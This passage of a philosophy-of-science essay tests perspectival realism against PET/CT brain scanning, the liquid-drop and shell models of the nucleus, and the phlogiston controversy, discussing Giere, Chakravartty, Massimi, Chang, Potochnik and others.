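Conditioned detection is more of a challenge for a realist. A scanning tunnelling microscope, which produces images of surfaces, resolves details down to about 0.1 nanometres across. Anything finer looks smudged in the image, although the surface itself is not smudged. Chakravartty admits that such cases lend some initial support to the view that we cannot know facts independent of perspective, but they don't clearly support the view that no such facts exist.

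He answers that instruments reveal dispositions, which are the ways things behave under particular conditions. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with it. This is a single disposition that shows itself only in some conditions, and it is a fact for everyone, so nobody infers that salt is soluble from one perspective and insoluble from another. In the same way, the man's cortex absorbs X-rays to a normal degree and takes up little of the tracer. Detecting the low uptake requires a PET scanner, but it is a fact about the cortex for everyone, not only for PET users.

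Giere could accept this and still say that all knowledge "comes from one perspective or another, not from no perspective at all", since even the absorption correction depends on a map of the tissue from another measurement. But this claim is about how people obtain knowledge. Someone whose friend looks smaller as she walks away can use what he knows about distance to judge her height, even though he always sees her from a particular position.

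According to Potters, in *Perspectivism and the epistemology of experimentation*, Massimi restricted perspectivism in response to Chakravartty's charge that Giere's view leads to irreducibly incompatible truths. She argued that perspectivists who want to be realists should consider only how scientists justify their claims. Potters also wants to study how perspectives help produce experimental claims. In the man's case, the choice of tracer affects which claims the doctors can produce, while the tests on phantoms help to justify them. A perspective can affect how claims are produced and justified without affecting whether they are true.

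### Looking and touching

Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks that the visual metaphor has confused this debate. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she separates three ideas that Giere uses together:

- Partiality: a model represents only some parts of the world.
- Interestedness: the interests of the people who build and use the model help to determine which parts.
- Interaction: the model results from a physical engagement with the world.

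She proposes touch as a better metaphor, because a person exploring an object by hand must make contact with it, usually for a reason, and feels only part of it at a time. She also objects that critics such as Chakravartty have considered only partiality and interestedness.

The scanners show that partiality, purpose and interaction can occur separately. The CT scan would be just as partial if a technician had run it by mistake. Interaction is most obvious in PET, because there would be no image without the injected tracer. The Compton telescope, by contrast, only received gamma rays that had left their sources long before. One critic of Chirimuuta has pointed out that this kind of astronomy is a problem for using touch as a metaphor for all of science.

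Interaction is the most promising of the three for a perspectivist who wants to go beyond ordinary realism, because on Chirimuuta's view scientists learn about the world by acting on it rather than by mirroring it. Malavolta e Silva, de Carvalho and Ferreira (2025), in *Ecological Perspectivism*, develop a similar idea from the psychology of perception. They hold that science gives us knowledge of affordances, the possibilities for interaction that the world offers to someone with particular abilities and instruments. For example, a staircase is climbable for an adult but not for a baby. The baby's parents can know both facts, and neither is true only for adults. Affordances are therefore relational, much like Chakravartty's dispositions, but truths about them are not relative.

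### Putting the scans together

Sandra Mitchell agrees with Giere that models are selective, but she does not conclude that knowledge stays inside separate perspectives. She argues that each model gives accurate but incomplete knowledge, and that scientists can integrate several to learn more about the same thing. Cat's review of the essay collection *Understanding Perspectivism* describes Mitchell's main example, research on protein structure. Physicists, chemists and biologists approach a protein differently, and findings from one field can limit which models are acceptable in another. Mitchell gives special weight to joint refinement, in which researchers adjust a model to fit data from more than one method.

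Hospitals use machines that combine PET and CT, which make a good test of her view. The patient lies on one bed and passes through both scanners, so a doctor can lay one image over the other. If the man had such a scan, the doctor could check that the region of low sugar use coincides with cortex that looks intact. A doctor with only the PET image might suspect that part of the cortex had died.

The machine also uses the CT scan to correct the PET scan for absorption. Software converts the CT image's values from X-ray energies to the higher energy of the gamma rays, which gives the map of tissue needed for the correction. This is close to what Mitchell means by integration, because measurements from one method make the results of another more accurate.

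Combining the scans also makes the two images less independent. Metal in the head, such as a clip on a blood vessel, can make the CT scanner overestimate absorption. The software then overcorrects the PET image and may create a bright spot where the tissue is no more active than its surroundings. Specialists guard against this by also checking the uncorrected PET image. The combined scan still leaves out a lot, including amyloid unless the patient has been injected with the right tracer. Integration therefore makes the picture less partial, but not complete. It works here because the two scans measure different properties of the same tissue. It is less clear how to integrate models that contradict each other, as some models of the atomic nucleus do.

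Integration may also fail because specialists have different commitments about what a good explanation is, which can prevent them from producing one together. Massimi and McCoy, who edited the collection, report that Melinda Fagan calls this the explanatory challenge for interdisciplinary research. For example, a neurologist may want to know how damage to the thalamus quietens the cortex. A speech therapist may care only about explanations that suggest an exercise, and a physicist may refuse to discuss the cause until someone has stated the measurement error.

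According to Cat, Fagan treats this more as a practical problem for science than as a philosophical objection to perspectivism. She draws on the debate about perspectives to classify relations between explanatory models as direct or indirect, and as relations of similarity or difference. A team that knows how its models are related can tell whether its members disagree about the patient or about what they want explained, but it can't use the classification to decide whose standards to adopt. If the therapist rejects the neurologist's explanation because it suggests no treatment, she is applying a different standard of acceptance but need not think the explanation is false.

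Some apparent disagreements are only about words. A radiologist may report that the man's language areas are normal, meaning that they have the usual shape and absorb X-rays normally, while a PET specialist reports that they are abnormal, meaning that they use too little sugar. Once each has said which feature they mean, anyone can accept both reports. Instruments and purposes affect which features and vocabulary people use in an explanation, but for truth to depend on perspective as well, a conflict would have to remain after such clarification. If the PET scan had shown normal sugar use in the same patch of thalamus that the radiologist had called dead, the conflict would have been real, because dead tissue uses no sugar. The doctors would then have looked for an error, such as a movement of the head between the two scans, rather than concluding that the tissue was dead for one machine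 and alive for the other.

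## Models of the atomic nucleus: whether incompatible explanations can all be true

Nuclear physicists have used two conflicting models of the atomic nucleus since about 1950. The nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, together called nucleons. Protons repel one another electrically, but a stronger attraction with a very short range holds the nucleus together. In the liquid-drop model, the nucleus is a droplet of fluid. In the shell model, it is a set of separate particles, each in its own orbit. LibreTexts' *Nuclear Models* describes two main classes of nuclear model: collective models, which include the liquid-drop model, and models of individual nucleons, which include the shell model.

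### A drop of nuclear fluid

George Gamow proposed the liquid-drop model in 1928. A molecule in a drop of water attracts only its near neighbours, and nucleons seem to do the same. The evidence is that the binding energy, which is the energy needed to separate a nucleus into its nucleons, grows roughly in proportion to the number of nucleons. If every nucleon attracted all the others, it would grow more like the square of that number.

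For a nucleus with Z protons and A nucleons in all, a common version of the formula, in millions of electronvolts (MeV), is:

B = 15.75A − 17.8A^(2/3) − 0.711Z²/A^(1/3) − 23.7(A − 2Z)²/A + a small pairing term

The first term represents each nucleon's attraction to its neighbours. Nucleons at the surface have fewer neighbours, so the second term subtracts an amount proportional to the surface area. The third term represents the electrical repulsion between protons. The last two terms, which favour equal numbers of protons and neutrons and even numbers of each, come from quantum mechanics and have no counterpart in a drop of water. Physicists choose the coefficients to fit measured nuclei. For uranium-238, which has 92 protons, the formula gives about 1,804 MeV, and the measured value is about 1,802.

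The model also explains fission. If a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits into two equal drops, their total surface area is 26% larger than before, which requires about 177 MeV, but the electrical energy falls by 37%, which releases about 360 MeV. The net release of roughly 184 MeV is close to the actual value of about 200 MeV. An undisturbed nucleus seldom splits because it would first have to stretch, and at the start the growing surface takes more energy than the weakening repulsion releases.

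Heyde (2013) connects the liquid drop model with Niels Bohr's 1936 idea of the compound nucleus. In Bohr's picture, a neutron that enters a nucleus collides with nucleons and soon shares its energy among all the nucleons in the nucleus.

The formula does worse for lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons. It gives about 1,624 MeV, but the true figure is about 1,636. According to FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model*, modelling the nucleus as a classical liquid with a few simple fixes cannot explain its spin, magnetism or gamma decay. The liquid drop model also doesn't explain why uranium usually splits into unequal pieces, one with about 140 nucleons and the other with about 95.

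### Nucleons in shells

Nuclei tend to be unusually stable if they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons, and lead-208 is an extreme case. Physicists call these numbers magic numbers. Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen independently explained the whole series in 1949.

In the shell model, each nucleon moves independently, subject only to the average pull of the others. Quantum mechanics allows it only certain energies. Under the Pauli exclusion principle, two protons or two neutrons cannot occupy the same state, so each energy level can hold only a limited number of each. The levels form groups, or shells, with energy gaps between them. A nucleus whose shells are full is hard to disturb because a nucleon would have to cross a gap to reach an empty state.

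If the average pull has the shape of a smooth bowl, the shells are full at 2, 8, 20, 40, 70 and 112, and only the first three match the observed numbers. Mayer and Jensen added a strong dependence on spin, so that a nucleon has less energy when its spin points the same way as its orbital motion. This moves a group of places down from each of the higher shells. The groups contain 8, 10, 12 and 14 places, so the shells are now full at 20 + 8 = 28, 40 + 10 = 50, 70 + 12 = 82 and 112 + 14 = 126.

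The shell model also explains the spins of many nuclei. In oxygen-17, the eight protons and eight of the nine neutrons fill their shells and contribute no net spin, so the nucleus has the spin of the ninth neutron. But adding up the energies of the occupied levels gives a poor estimate of the total binding energy, and particles in fixed orbits do not explain how a nucleus stretches and splits. Many nuclei between the magic numbers also rotate or vibrate as a whole. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory describes a third model, by Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson, that adds these motions to the shells.

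The liquid-drop and shell models differ on at least three points:

| | Liquid drop | Shells |
|---|---|---|
| How a nucleon moves | It constantly collides with its neighbours. | It crosses the nucleus with hardly any collisions. |
| What kind of thing the nucleus is | A classical fluid | A system of quantum particles |
| What its energy depends on | The total numbers of protons and neutrons | Which levels the nucleons occupy |

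The models disagree most sharply about collisions, since a nucleon in a given nucleus cannot both collide constantly and hardly collide at all. Niels Bohr objected to early shell models because the force between neighbouring nucleons seemed far too strong for them to move independently. The other disagreements are less sharp, as one could treat the classical fluid as an approximation, because a drop of water also consists of quantum particles, and the two accounts of energy may differ only in detail.

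### Morrison's charge

What philosophers call the problem of inconsistent models arises when several successful models of the same thing attribute properties to it that it cannot have together. Researchers may similarly give conflicting accounts of one neural network. The problem threatens realism because realists treat a model's success as evidence that the model is at least partly true.

In 2011, Margaret Morrison used the nucleus to argue that perspectivism does not help with incompatible models. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her argument, physicists have more than two dozen models of the nucleus, most of them incompatible. A perspectivist might say that the nucleus is a classical object from the perspective of the liquid-drop model and a quantum object from that of the shell model. But physicists know that it is a quantum object and keep the liquid-drop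 model because it predicts well, so calling the model true from its own perspective adds nothing to calling it useful. Morrison concludes that perspectivism here is "simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism". A realist cannot solve the problem by choosing the shell model, because it also fails for many experiments.

Physicists often describe their models in a way that fits her view. In *Nuclear models*, Inglis (1969) presented the shell and liquid-drop models as simplifications, each useful in appropriate circumstances.

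The encyclopedia objects that Morrison assumes the nucleus has definite properties whatever model anyone uses, which Giere would probably not accept. But her assumption is modest, because physicists test both models against the same binding energy for lead, 1,636 MeV, which they could not do if each model described a different nucleus. Chakravartty warns that if each model in use made its own description true, the world would contain "Frankenstein facts", such as water that is both continuous and made of separate particles.

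Morrison's conclusion is harder to defend, because a model can be partly true. Massimi (2018), in *Perspectival modeling*, mentions a realist who accepts the liquid-drop model's account of how fission releases energy but not its picture of an incompressible fluid. That realist needs a reason for this choice other than already knowing which parts failed. The formula provides part of the reason. It requires nucleons to attract only their near neighbours and to pack at about the same density in every nucleus, both of which experiments support, but it does not require them to collide constantly.

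### Properties that show only in some conditions

Alexander Rueger suggested in 2005 that models conflict only if we take them to describe intrinsic properties, which a thing has by itself. He proposed that different models of a flowing fluid each describe how the fluid looks from a certain perspective. The same thing can have two such relational properties, just as a house can be to the left of one person and to the right of another. If we applied his proposal to the nucleus, we would say that the nucleus looks like a drop in fission experiments and like a set of shells when an experimenter excites a single nucleon.

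On this view, only the nucleus and its relations to the conditions of each experiment remain real. But an instrumentalist would also agree that the nucleus looks like a drop in some experiments. To claim more than the instrumentalist does, Rueger needs to explain why it looks that way. Sorting the models by experiment also fails for fission, where the drop model accounts for the energy released and the shell model helps explain why the pieces are unequal.

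Vilen Strutinsky combined the liquid-drop and shell models in the 1960s. He used the liquid-drop model for the part of the energy that changes smoothly as nuclei grow or stretch, and the shell model for the departures from it. For some heavy nuclei, his method gives an energy barrier with two humps instead of one. This explained why certain nuclei stay stretched for a short time, in the dip between the humps, before they split.

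Later, Rueger (2016), in *Perspectival realism and incompatible models*, conceded much of the point. He argued that incompatible models are reconciled by relations between them, typically ones in which one model approaches another in some limit, and that realists already appealed to these relations. He doubted that perspectivism has a clear advantage over realism here, but thought that the relations contain a narrower notion of perspective, which is part of the models themselves. Strutinsky's method illustrates what this notion might mean. Physicists choose how much to average over the energy levels, but they don't choose the result. Averaging over many levels gives a smooth energy like that of the drop, while examining the levels one by one shows the gaps.

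Chakravartty builds on Rueger's earlier proposal but treats the properties as dispositions, like the solubility of salt. A thing has its dispositions by itself, even though we describe them through its relations to other things. A uranium nucleus, for example, could be disposed both to share out the energy of an incoming neutron and to let its nucleons move almost freely when it is undisturbed. These dispositions do not conflict, because they show in different circumstances.

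He then applies the idea of contrast to questions of the form "What is it?". On his view, someone who asks this wants to know which of a thing's dispositions matter in circumstances x as opposed to y, where the circumstances include the experiment and the scientist's aims. The answer to "What is water?" may be a continuous medium when someone is studying waves, and separate particles when someone is studying how a dye spreads. If each answer describes how water behaves, both are true, and not just from a perspective. For nuclei, the corresponding question might be what uranium is like when a neutron has just struck it, as opposed to when nothing has.

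Chemists can explain salt's disposition to dissolve by the forces between molecules, and physicists can explain the behavior of nucleons in a similar way. Two nucleons can collide only if both have empty states to move into. In an undisturbed nucleus, the states they have enough energy to reach are full, so most collisions cannot happen, however strong the force between nucleons. An incoming neutron brings enough extra energy to reach empty states, which makes collisions possible. Bohr was right that the force is strong but wrong to infer that nucleons could not move independently.

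Chakravartty says that we can know dispositions without any such underlying explanation, and he gives the wave-like behaviour of light as an example. This answers someone who thinks we know only perspectival facts, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to keep the models' explanations, because the liquid-drop model is supposed to explain the nucleus's disposition to split. Replacing "the nucleus is a drop" with "the nucleus behaves like a drop when a neutron strikes it" removes the contradiction by removing much of what the model used to explain the splitting. On this view, the nucleus really has all its dispositions, and only the choice of which ones to ask about is perspectival.

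In *Models of the Nucleus*, Penn tries to keep more of what the models describe by arguing that they contradict each other about things, such as the nucleus and its parts, but agree about processes. He says we may infer the processes from experiments because what happens inside the nucleus connects the experimenter's intervention to the signal that comes out. This view, which he calls process realism, suits fission well, since the stretching and splitting are real whether or not the nucleus is a fluid. But whether nucleons collide often is also a question about a process, and the models agree on it only once someone has specified the energy. The exclusion principle, which explains why the energy matters, is a claim about things, namely nucleons.

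### What a nucleus could do

Massimi rejects the assumption that a model represents its target by matching its features one-to-one. She argues that the problem of inconsistent models depends on this hidden premise and a second one, that a model's claims are true because the target has certain essential properties. If the nucleus were essentially a drop and essentially a set of shells, it would have two incompatible natures.

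She argues against the idea of matching by pointing out that a postage stamp can show every pillar of the Forth Bridge without being a scientific model of it. This shows that matching is not enough for a scientific model, but the liquid-drop and shell models might still need to match the nucleus in some respects. The conflict also doesn't depend on essential properties. Two witnesses who give different colours for the same car contradict each other, although no car is essentially red. Claims about how often nucleons collide can likewise conflict whether or not colliding is part of a nucleus's nature.

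Her own proposal is that some models are valuable because they tell us what is possible. Her main examples come from the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists were searching for hypothetical particles. One version of the theory had 19 adjustable numbers, so physicists could not check every combination of values. They selected 310,327 from a pool of 500 million and compared them with the data. These combinations contradict one another about the particles' masses, but nobody believes they are all true. Each describes a way the world might be, and ruling some out is progress even if the particles do not exist.

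This may not apply to the nucleus. In the same article, Massimi distinguishes such models from those that describe things already known to exist, and nobody doubts that lead nuclei exist. She nevertheless made the nucleus a main case in a later book, *Perspectival Realism*. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she treats models there as "inferential blueprints" that let communities of scientists draw conclusions about what could happen. Another review, *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi*, describes how mineralogists, meteorologists and chemists gathered data on how common different isotopes are. Inferring from these data which nuclei are stable requires a model that explains why some are stable and others are not.

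The heaviest elements are a good test of her view. In the liquid-drop model, a nucleus with 114 protons has almost no barrier against fission and should split almost instantly. In the 1960s, physicists who added shell effects predicted that some nuclei of about this size could last much longer. Researchers at Dubna in Russia reported making element 114 in 1999, and some of its nuclei survive for about two seconds. So models do give knowledge of possibilities, including ones nobody had yet observed. But models can also contradict each other about what is possible, and a model in which no such nucleus can survive for two seconds is wrong on that point. Treating the models as guides to possibility explains why physicists keep several of them, but it does not make all their claims compatible.

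Massimi's realism rests on what she calls lawlike dependencies, such as the connection between the number of protons in a nucleus and its stability. These hold whatever model or language scientists use. But the inferences a community can draw from its data, and how it justifies them, depend on its perspective. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the view is realist only where it is not perspectival, and need not be realist where it is. The first half of the objection is correct, but Massimi could accept it, since she applies perspectivism to justification and not to truth. This makes her position closer to ordinary realism than its name suggests, although she adds an account of how claims can pass tests from more than one perspective.

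### Starting from the forces

Physicists can now calculate the properties of some nuclei from the forces between nucleons (protons and neutrons). They determine these forces mainly from experiments that scatter nucleons off one another and from the lightest nuclei, then approximately solve the quantum equations for a larger nucleus. In the 1990s these *ab initio* calculations (Latin for "from the beginning") were feasible only for light nuclei, but in 2022 a team published one for the heavy nucleus lead-208.

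Physicists don't have to assume that the nucleus is a fluid, or put in the magic numbers, to do such a calculation. For example, the extra stability of calcium with 28 neutrons follows from the equations, but only if they include forces that act among three nucleons at once. Some methods start with nucleons in shells, but only as a first approximation, which the calculation then corrects.

This removes much of the conflict. Both models approximate one quantum description, which shows where each is reliable. The liquid-drop formula works because the nuclear attraction is short-range and the density is nearly constant, and the shells appear because of the exclusion principle. Morrison is right that the nucleus is not a classical fluid from any perspective. But physicists understand more about why the fluid picture succeeds than an instrumentalist would require, and their explanation does not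 rely on perspectivism.

The unification is incomplete. Uranium fission is still too complicated to calculate directly from the forces between nucleons, so physicists use more approximate methods. Their descriptions of these forces also contain constants fitted to data, because deriving them from quarks, the particles inside nucleons, is extremely difficult. Physicists will therefore keep using several models, but for practical reasons that a realist can accept.

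One kind of relativity remains even in the new calculations. Physicists can rewrite the forces so that nucleons repel each other less strongly at very short distances, without changing any measurable energy, but this changes how many nucleons count as occupying a given level. "This level is 70% full" is therefore true only relative to a way of writing the forces, just as the height of a hill depends on whether one measures from sea level or from the valley floor. Physicists can convert one description into the other, and they agree on how much energy it takes to remove a nucleon. Once they have stated which description they are using, everyone can accept the claim about the level as true.

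## Phlogiston: whether a shared perspective shows what exists

Physicists who disagree about how to model the nucleus still agree that nuclei exist. For much of the eighteenth century, European chemists agreed about as widely that burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston. Chemists today hold that phlogiston does not exist. People who share a perspective can therefore use it to explain a good deal and still be wrong about what exists. Philosophers disagree about what, besides agreement, would justify believing in something like phlogiston.

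### Burning as a loss

Georg Ernst Stahl, a German physician and chemist, developed the phlogiston theory in the early 1700s from the ideas of Johann Joachim Becher. According to the theory, a candle burns because its wax is rich in phlogiston, which escapes in the flame. Chemists took charcoal to be nearly pure phlogiston because it leaves little ash. They explained that a candle under a glass jar soon goes out because the air in the jar can hold only so much phlogiston, and that a mouse in the jar dies for the same reason, since animals breathe phlogiston out. Joseph Priestley, an English minister and chemist, found in 1771 that a sprig of mint could make such air fit for a candle again, and he came to think that plants remove phlogiston from air.

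Tin heated in air turns into a dull white powder. Chemists called such a powder a calx and the process calcination. They held that a metal is a calx combined with phlogiston, which the heat drives out. Heating a calx with charcoal usually brings the metal back, and they thought this was because the charcoal supplies new phlogiston. The theory also explained why metals resemble one another more than their calces do. Tin's calx is white, copper's is black and one of iron's is red, but the metals are all shiny and most are easy to hammer into shape. Chemists attributed this likeness to the phlogiston they believed all metals contain.

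The theory also led to experiments. Priestley came to believe that inflammable air, which we call hydrogen, was almost pure phlogiston. If so, a calx should absorb it and become a metal. In the early 1780s he put a calx of lead in a jar of inflammable air standing over water, and heated the calx with a burning lens. The gas disappeared and lead formed, as he expected. Chemists now say that the hydrogen combined with oxygen from the calx to make water, which Priestley was unlikely to notice in a jar that stood over water.

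### The extra weight

A metal that loses phlogiston should become lighter, but chemists had known since the seventeenth century that metals gain weight when they turn into calx. For example, 100 grams of tin produce about 127 grams of calx. Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau suggested in 1772 that phlogiston is lighter than air and buoys the metal up. This cannot explain the gain, because air buoys a body up only by the weight of the air it displaces, and 100 grams of tin displace less than a fiftieth of a gram of air.

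Antoine Lavoisier, in Paris, concluded that the metal takes something in. In 1774 he heated tin in a sealed glass vessel and found that the vessel and its contents weighed the same afterwards. When he opened it, air rushed in, and the weight of this air was close to what the tin had gained. In another experiment he heated mercury for twelve days beside about 50 cubic inches of air, of which between 42 and 43 remained. He collected 45 grains of red calx and heated it more strongly, which produced 41.5 grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. He later gave the name oxygen to the substance that the metal had absorbed.

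Lavoisier still had to explain the heat and light of a fire. He proposed that oxygen gas contains caloric, a weightless fluid, which escapes when the oxygen combines with a burning body. In 1789 he listed caloric among the simple substances, alongside oxygen. Physicists abandoned it in the nineteenth century, when they began to treat heat as a form of energy. Lavoisier could not explain why metals are alike, since he regarded each metal as a simple substance.

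The extra weight did not refute every version of the phlogiston theory. Henry Cavendish proposed in 1784 that what Lavoisier called oxygen was water without its phlogiston. In his view, a metal that combines with it loses phlogiston and gains water, which accounts for the extra weight. Cavendish thought experiments could hardly decide between the two accounts, and he kept the older one. Richard Kirwan, another defender of phlogiston, thought the metal absorbed fixed air (carbon dioxide) instead. Lavoisier's followers had the advantage that they could track the weight of oxygen from one reaction to the next, whereas the defenders of phlogiston could not agree on what phlogiston weighed or what replaced it.

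### What the theory committed its users to

An *ontological commitment* of a theory is something that anyone who accepts the theory must also accept as existing. In 1948 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the standard test, which is to rewrite the theory in the notation of logic, where "every" and "there is" apply to variables such as x and y. The theory is committed to whatever those variables must range over for its claims to be true. "Some dogs are white", for example, requires white dogs to exist, but not a further thing called whiteness.

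"Every metal contains phlogiston" becomes:

∀x (Metal(x) → ∃y (Phlogiston(y) ∧ Contains(x, y)))

In words, every metal contains something that is phlogiston. Since metals exist, this can be true only if phlogiston exists. A chemist who accepted the sentence was therefore committed to the existence of phlogiston, even if he had never thought about what exists in general.

He could have avoided the commitment by saying only, as an instrumentalist would, that metals behave as if they contained phlogiston. Or he could have used "contains phlogiston" to mean only "can burn or calcine", but then he could not have explained why tin calcines by saying that it contains phlogiston.

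Quine's test works equally well on false theories. It identifies what people must believe exists if they accept a theory, and Quine was clear that it does not settle whether they are right. By this test, anyone who accepts Lavoisier's chemistry must believe in caloric as well as oxygen.

### How much agreement proves

Chemists who share a theory share its commitments. Their agreement is much more useful for correcting individual mistakes than as evidence that the thing they believe in exists. In August 1774 Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and obtained a gas in which a candle burned with a remarkably strong flame. He worried that his sample was not genuine, so he got another from Cadet, a Paris chemist with a good reputation, and it gave the same gas. This ruled out a bad sample but did not show that Priestley was right to call the gas "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with so little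 phlogiston that it readily absorbs more.

Agreement is strong evidence only if each person could have been wrong independently of the others. Suppose ten chemists test for a substance with a method that is right nine times out of ten, and all ten report finding it. If the odds were even beforehand and their errors are independent, the odds that the substance exists are about 3.5 billion to one. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that a shared assumption would make them all report the substance whether or not it exists, the odds fall to about four to one. With a hundred chemists they fall almost to even, because a hundred people who each err a tenth of the time would almost never all agree without such an assumption.

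The phlogiston chemists shared an assumption of this kind, that a flame is something leaving the burning body. Repeating the experiments could not show that the assumption was false as long as everyone used it to interpret the results. Researchers who share a vocabulary for the features inside a neural network face a similar risk.

Giere relies on agreement to keep his perspectivism from becoming relativism. He counts judgements of colour as objective because people with the same kind of colour vision reliably agree on them. This excludes the view that anything is true if somebody believes it. If a chemist in 1770 had claimed that gold loses its phlogiston over a candle, nobody could have repeated the result. But chemists who shared the phlogiston theory reliably agreed that tin contains phlogiston, so by Giere's standard that judgement was objective too.

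In a passage that Potters discusses, Giere also considers conflicts between perspectives. He imagines two detectors that should both respond to gamma rays of 10 million electronvolts. One indicates a strong flow from a source and the other almost none. Giere says that scientists would conclude that one detector was faulty and look for the fault, because they proceed "as though nature has a unique causal structure". He recommends this as a rule of method rather than asserting it as a fact about nature. On his view, chemists needed to compare their results with those of people who worked differently, and to treat a conflict as a sign of error. The rule is sensible, but the best reason to follow it is that both parties are studying the same world and can be wrong about it, as realists believe.

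### Existence inside a framework

Hasok Chang rejects the idea that chemists could find out what exists independently of every way of describing it. Massimi and McCoy write in the introduction to their collection that its case studies carry no risk of turning facts into constructions. Chang's chapter in the collection goes further, arguing that people can think about nature only through concepts, that they choose among different systems of concepts, and that "ontology itself is perspectival". In his view, there may be a world beyond all concepts, but nobody can say anything about what it contains.

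Chang judges truth by *operational coherence*, which an activity has when its parts fit together so as to achieve its aim. Lighting a match requires a few well-coordinated movements, while satellite navigation requires clocks, rockets and several physical theories to work together. On his account, a statement is true in given circumstances if a coherent activity needs it or needs people to believe it. Truth therefore comes in degrees and applies within a domain, so Newton's mechanics is still true of large, slow objects. Chang does not think a community can make something true by agreeing on it, because nature can make an activity fail however many people believe in it. He therefore regards his view as a kind of realism.

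In his 2012 book *Is Water H₂O?*, Chang argues that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon, because Lavoisier's system also had serious faults and they would have learned more by keeping both. His strongest example is the likeness between metals, which the oxygen theory left unexplained for more than a century. Physicists now attribute the shine of metals to electrons that move freely through them. When tin calcines, it loses some of its electrons to oxygen, so the phlogiston chemists were right that metals share something they lose in calcination. But the electrons stay in the calx, bound to the oxygen, whereas phlogiston was thought to escape into the air.

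The example is a good reason to pursue two theories at once, but a weaker reason to let existence depend on the theory. Lavoisier's followers could heat a calx with charcoal just as successfully while believing that the charcoal removed oxygen. If a coherent activity "needs" only the beliefs it could not do without, smelting did not make it true that metals contain phlogiston. If it "needs" whatever beliefs its participants use, the requirement excludes very little, and it also becomes true that caloric exists.

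Chang can reply that each belief was needed within its own system of practice and that the two systems do not contradict each other, since they use different concepts. Cavendish's translation suggests that the two camps understood each other better than this reply implies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related difficulty that Chang leaves no way to separate the world's contribution to knowledge from people's. The comparison with eyesight, which made perspectivism attractive, then gives it little support, because we can describe an eye and the scene in front of it separately.

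### Claims that other perspectives can assess

Massimi's *Scientific Perspectivism and Its Foes* (2012) uses J. J. Thomson's work on cathode rays in the 1890s to illustrate her view that justification depends on perspective but truth does not. As Potters recounts, Thomson concluded that the rays consist of tiny, negatively charged particles, now called electrons, and that these particles were structures in the ether, the medium that physicists then thought filled space. He could not show that his electrometer was reliable just by pointing to its results, so he had to test and calibrate it separately, drawing on other things he believed. His justification therefore depended on his perspective, but whether electrons are structures in an ether did not, and later findings led him to give up the claim about the ether.

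According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimi later adapted the philosopher John MacFarlane's distinction between the context in which people use a claim and the context in which they assess it. In her account, each perspective sets standards for its own claims and also serves as a standpoint for judging the claims of other perspectives. Newton and a present-day particle physicist both demand precision, for example, but they expect different amounts of it. Scientists must put forward claims that can meet such standards in later and rival perspectives as well as in their own, but the truth of those claims is not relative to any perspective.

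Kirwan published a defence of phlogiston in 1787. Marie-Anne Lavoisier translated it into French, and her husband and his allies printed the translation with their own replies. Kirwan and his critics accepted many of the same measurements and could argue about which theory accounted for them better. He gave up phlogiston in 1791. Standards had also changed. Many earlier chemists had treated the weight that metals gain when heated in air as a minor puzzle, while Lavoisier expected a theory to account for all of it. Massimi can say that Stahl's followers were justified by the standards of their time and that phlogiston never existed.

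But a claim can pass an outside assessment and still be false. Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low, and caloric survived for decades in both physics and chemistry. On Massimi's view, outside assessment makes commitment to a claim better justified, but later scientists may still have to withdraw that commitment.

In a critical notice of Massimi's book *Perspectival Realism*, Potochnik doubts that such assessments happen often. Massimi defines a perspective very broadly, to include a community's claims, its instruments and theories, and the principles by which it judges them reliable. Potochnik suggests that communities that do negotiate may already share part of a perspective, in which case it is unclear whether their differences lead them to knowledge. The phlogiston dispute supports this suggestion, since Kirwan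 and Lavoisier had similar apparatus and both trusted the balance. But Priestley also had similar apparatus and trusted the balance, and he was still defending phlogiston in 1800.

Potochnik also questions whether we should expect communities to converge. She cites Helen Longino's finding that behavioural geneticists, molecular geneticists and neuroscientists each define aggression in their own way and go on doing so, because each definition suits their aims. The question of what exists may then have an answer only relative to certain assumptions and purposes. Potochnik suggests realism about patterns in place of Massimi's realism about natural kinds, such as electrons or bees. Realism about patterns fits the phlogiston case fairly well. Stahl's followers were right that burning, calcination and breathing belong together, although the substance they thought united them does not exist. But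 a realist about patterns still has to say whether the calx contains oxygen, and no chemist would say that the answer depends on one's purposes.

### When nobody knows whether a test works

Potters objects that Massimi explains only how scientists recognise a reliable experiment, not how they produce one when its reliability is in doubt. He uses Uljana Feest's study of the "Mozart effect". In the original experiments, people did better on three spatial tasks from an intelligence test after hearing a Mozart sonata than after relaxing music or silence. Critics argued that cheerful music merely improves people's mood, and others found no effect when they used different tests. The original researchers replied that the effect applied only to one kind of spatial reasoning. Nobody could settle who had done the experiment properly, because there was no established theory of what the tests measured.

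Chemists had a similar problem with Priestley's test for the quality of air. He mixed a sample with nitrous air (nitric oxide) over water and measured how much the volume shrank. He thought the nitrous air gave its phlogiston to the sample, so a large reduction meant the sample had contained little phlogiston. Lavoisier took the same reduction to mean that the sample had contained a lot of oxygen. The two chemists could agree on the reading and on which air was better for breathing while disagreeing about what the test measured.

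In Potters' view, a scientist cannot tell from her own perspective alone that her experiment is reliable. Other people have to understand what she did, reproduce it in their own way and recognise it as reliable from their own perspectives. This may reveal assumptions she did not know she was making. Lavoisier reproduced Priestley's gas and interpreted it differently, which justified both men in believing that the red calx gives off a gas in which candles burn strongly, but did not justify a belief in phlogiston. Potters thus allows commitment to whatever survives reproduction by people with different assumptions. He does not say how different their assumptions must be, and other phlogiston chemists had reproduced one another's results for decades.

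### Keeping what depends on what

Juha Saatsi, also writing in Massimi and McCoy's collection, asks for a smaller commitment. He holds that an explanation succeeds if it correctly states how one thing depends on another, so that someone who understands it can work out what would have happened if things had been different. False beliefs about what the world contains can help people grasp such a dependence, which holds regardless of those beliefs.

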